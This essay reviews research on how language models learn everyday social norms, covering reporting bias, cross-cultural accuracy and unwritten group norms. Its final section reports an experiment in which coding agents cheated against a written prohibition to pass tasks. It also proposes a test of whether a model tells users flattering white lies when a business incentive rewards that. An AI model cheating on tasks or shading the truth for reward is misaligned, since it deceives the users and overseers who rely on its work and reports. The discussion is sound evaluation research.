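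Newer models did nearly as well by this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average than 98.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0 percent. The comparison favors the models, because they estimated the average while participants gave their own opinions. Even so, the results show that a model can learn from text alone what Americans think of many minor acts, most of which people could avoid without giving anything up.

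GPT-4.5 made its largest errors on harmless behavior. It estimated 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7, and 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. It was too lenient about drinking water at a job interview, estimating 7.9 where people gave 5.4. Some of these phrases are ambiguous, so the model's estimates and the participants' ratings may reflect different situations. Someone reading in church, for example, may be following the service or reading a novel.

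Another possible cause is *reporting bias*, people's tendency to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone does. Suppose diners return 98 percent of their trays, and people write about one in 10,000 returned trays and one in 100 abandoned trays. For every 100,000 trays, there would be about 10 mentions of returned trays and 20 of abandoned ones. A model that treated these mentions as a representative sample would estimate that diners abandon two-thirds of their trays.

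But the same mentions might teach a model the norm quite well, because many of them would be complaints, and a written complaint is a sanction that a model can learn from long afterward. Reporting bias is a bigger problem for norms that nobody breaks or discusses. For example, people have little reason to write that it is fine to wave to a friend in your room, and they seldom complain about anyone who does.

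### Differences between societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found much weaker results when they compared societies. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviors in each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average ratings in each society.

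All four models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43 to 49 percent of the real spread. They also often misjudged which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. With GPT-5's average figures, a real one-point difference between two societies would typically appear in its estimates as a difference of only about 0.13 points.

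The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting but poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviors, they tended to be more accurate when more of the people who saw a problem with a behavior called it vulgar (a correlation of 0.88). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss cultural differences over vulgar conduct more explicitly in writing. This fits reporting bias, since people would then write least about the most ordinary behavior. But it is only one possible explanation, and testing it directly would require measuring how often people in each society write about each behavior.

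The models may also have learned more than these estimates show. When Eriksson and colleagues asked in local languages about 30 scenarios in 16 societies, the average correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, but most of the errors remained. For example, none of the models reproduced the real differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the questions were in English or Arabic. When a prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was the second closest. A user in another country who asks a general question about manners may therefore get an answer based on the model's estimate of American manners.

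### Norms that nobody has written down

Even perfect knowledge of each country's norms wouldn't cover the norms of a particular office or group of friends. Wynn and colleagues argue that norms are too numerous and change too quickly for a model to rely on what it learned in training. Groups can develop new norms within a single series of interactions, and many of these are as arbitrary as a dress code. Wynn and colleagues also argue that most alignment methods, including Constitutional AI, aim to match individuals' preferences or an average of them, whereas a norm belongs to a group that enforces it.

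A written rule can help an AI follow a local norm if someone supplies it. In NormGym, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm roughly doubled its success. But members of a group often can't list their own norms because they have followed them so long that they no longer notice them. When a newcomer breaks one, the group usually responds with silence or a cold look, which doesn't identify the rule.

People who teach a newcomer tend to mix explanation with correction. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, a 2022 report by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, tested such a mixture on a simulated robot. The robot had to reach a goal in a grid of 50 colored cells without entering cells of a prohibited color, and it had no information about what any of the colors meant. At each step, a simulated teacher either indicated the best action or scored the action the robot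 had just taken.

More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach its goal. The best compromise was 70 percent instruction and 30 percent evaluation, although the proportions made only a modest difference. How the teacher evaluated actions mattered more. Robots that planned ahead reached the goal but broke many rules when the teacher scored actions by their long-term consequences, given the robot's current behavior. They learned to reach the goal and follow the rules when the teacher judged only the latest action and penalized violations immediately.

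In this experiment, "instruction" meant pointing out the right move, not stating a rule in words. A teacher who said "never enter the red rooms" would have conveyed in one sentence what the robot had to piece together from many corrections. But the result suggests how stated rules and corrections could work together. In a new office, a colleague could tell an assistant the norms that come to mind, then correct it when it breaks one that nobody thought to mention. Human teachers may be less consistent than the simulated ones, and Hsiung and colleagues planned to test their method with people next.

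### When the written rule becomes costly to follow

A developer can write that honesty comes before a user's approval, but the trained model may not behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow its Model Spec, for several reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the document and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model trained on thousands of candid replies about poems and presents may have learned to avoid white lies in general, or only to be frank about poems and presents.

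To find out, the developer has to observe the model, but its truthful answers are weak evidence if it had no reason to lie. Guo and Wolfe's prompts mostly describe simple, everyday situations, and they intend to add harder and more adversarial ones. Until then, a high score is mainly evidence about cases where following the Spec is easy.

Vaid's programming experiment is closer to a test of a written rule under pressure, because agents that didn't cheat risked failing their task. Far more agents broke the same written prohibition when the instructions suggested that cheating would succeed. But that suggestion may also have made the prohibition seem less serious, so the experiment can't show how much weight the agents gave the prohibition.

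Researchers could test the rule against white lies more cleanly by having a model judge the same mediocre poem under three conditions. In the first, the user asks for an opinion. In the second, the user adds that criticism would be crushing. In the third, the company running the service has told the model that its job is to keep customers, and the user is thinking of canceling. None of these conditions includes an explicit instruction to lie, so under both companies' rules the model should be equally truthful in all three, although it may be gentler in the second. If it told white lies in 0.1 percent of conversations in the first condition and 12 percent in the third, it would have learned to treat honesty as one consideration among several, which a large enough reward could outweigh.
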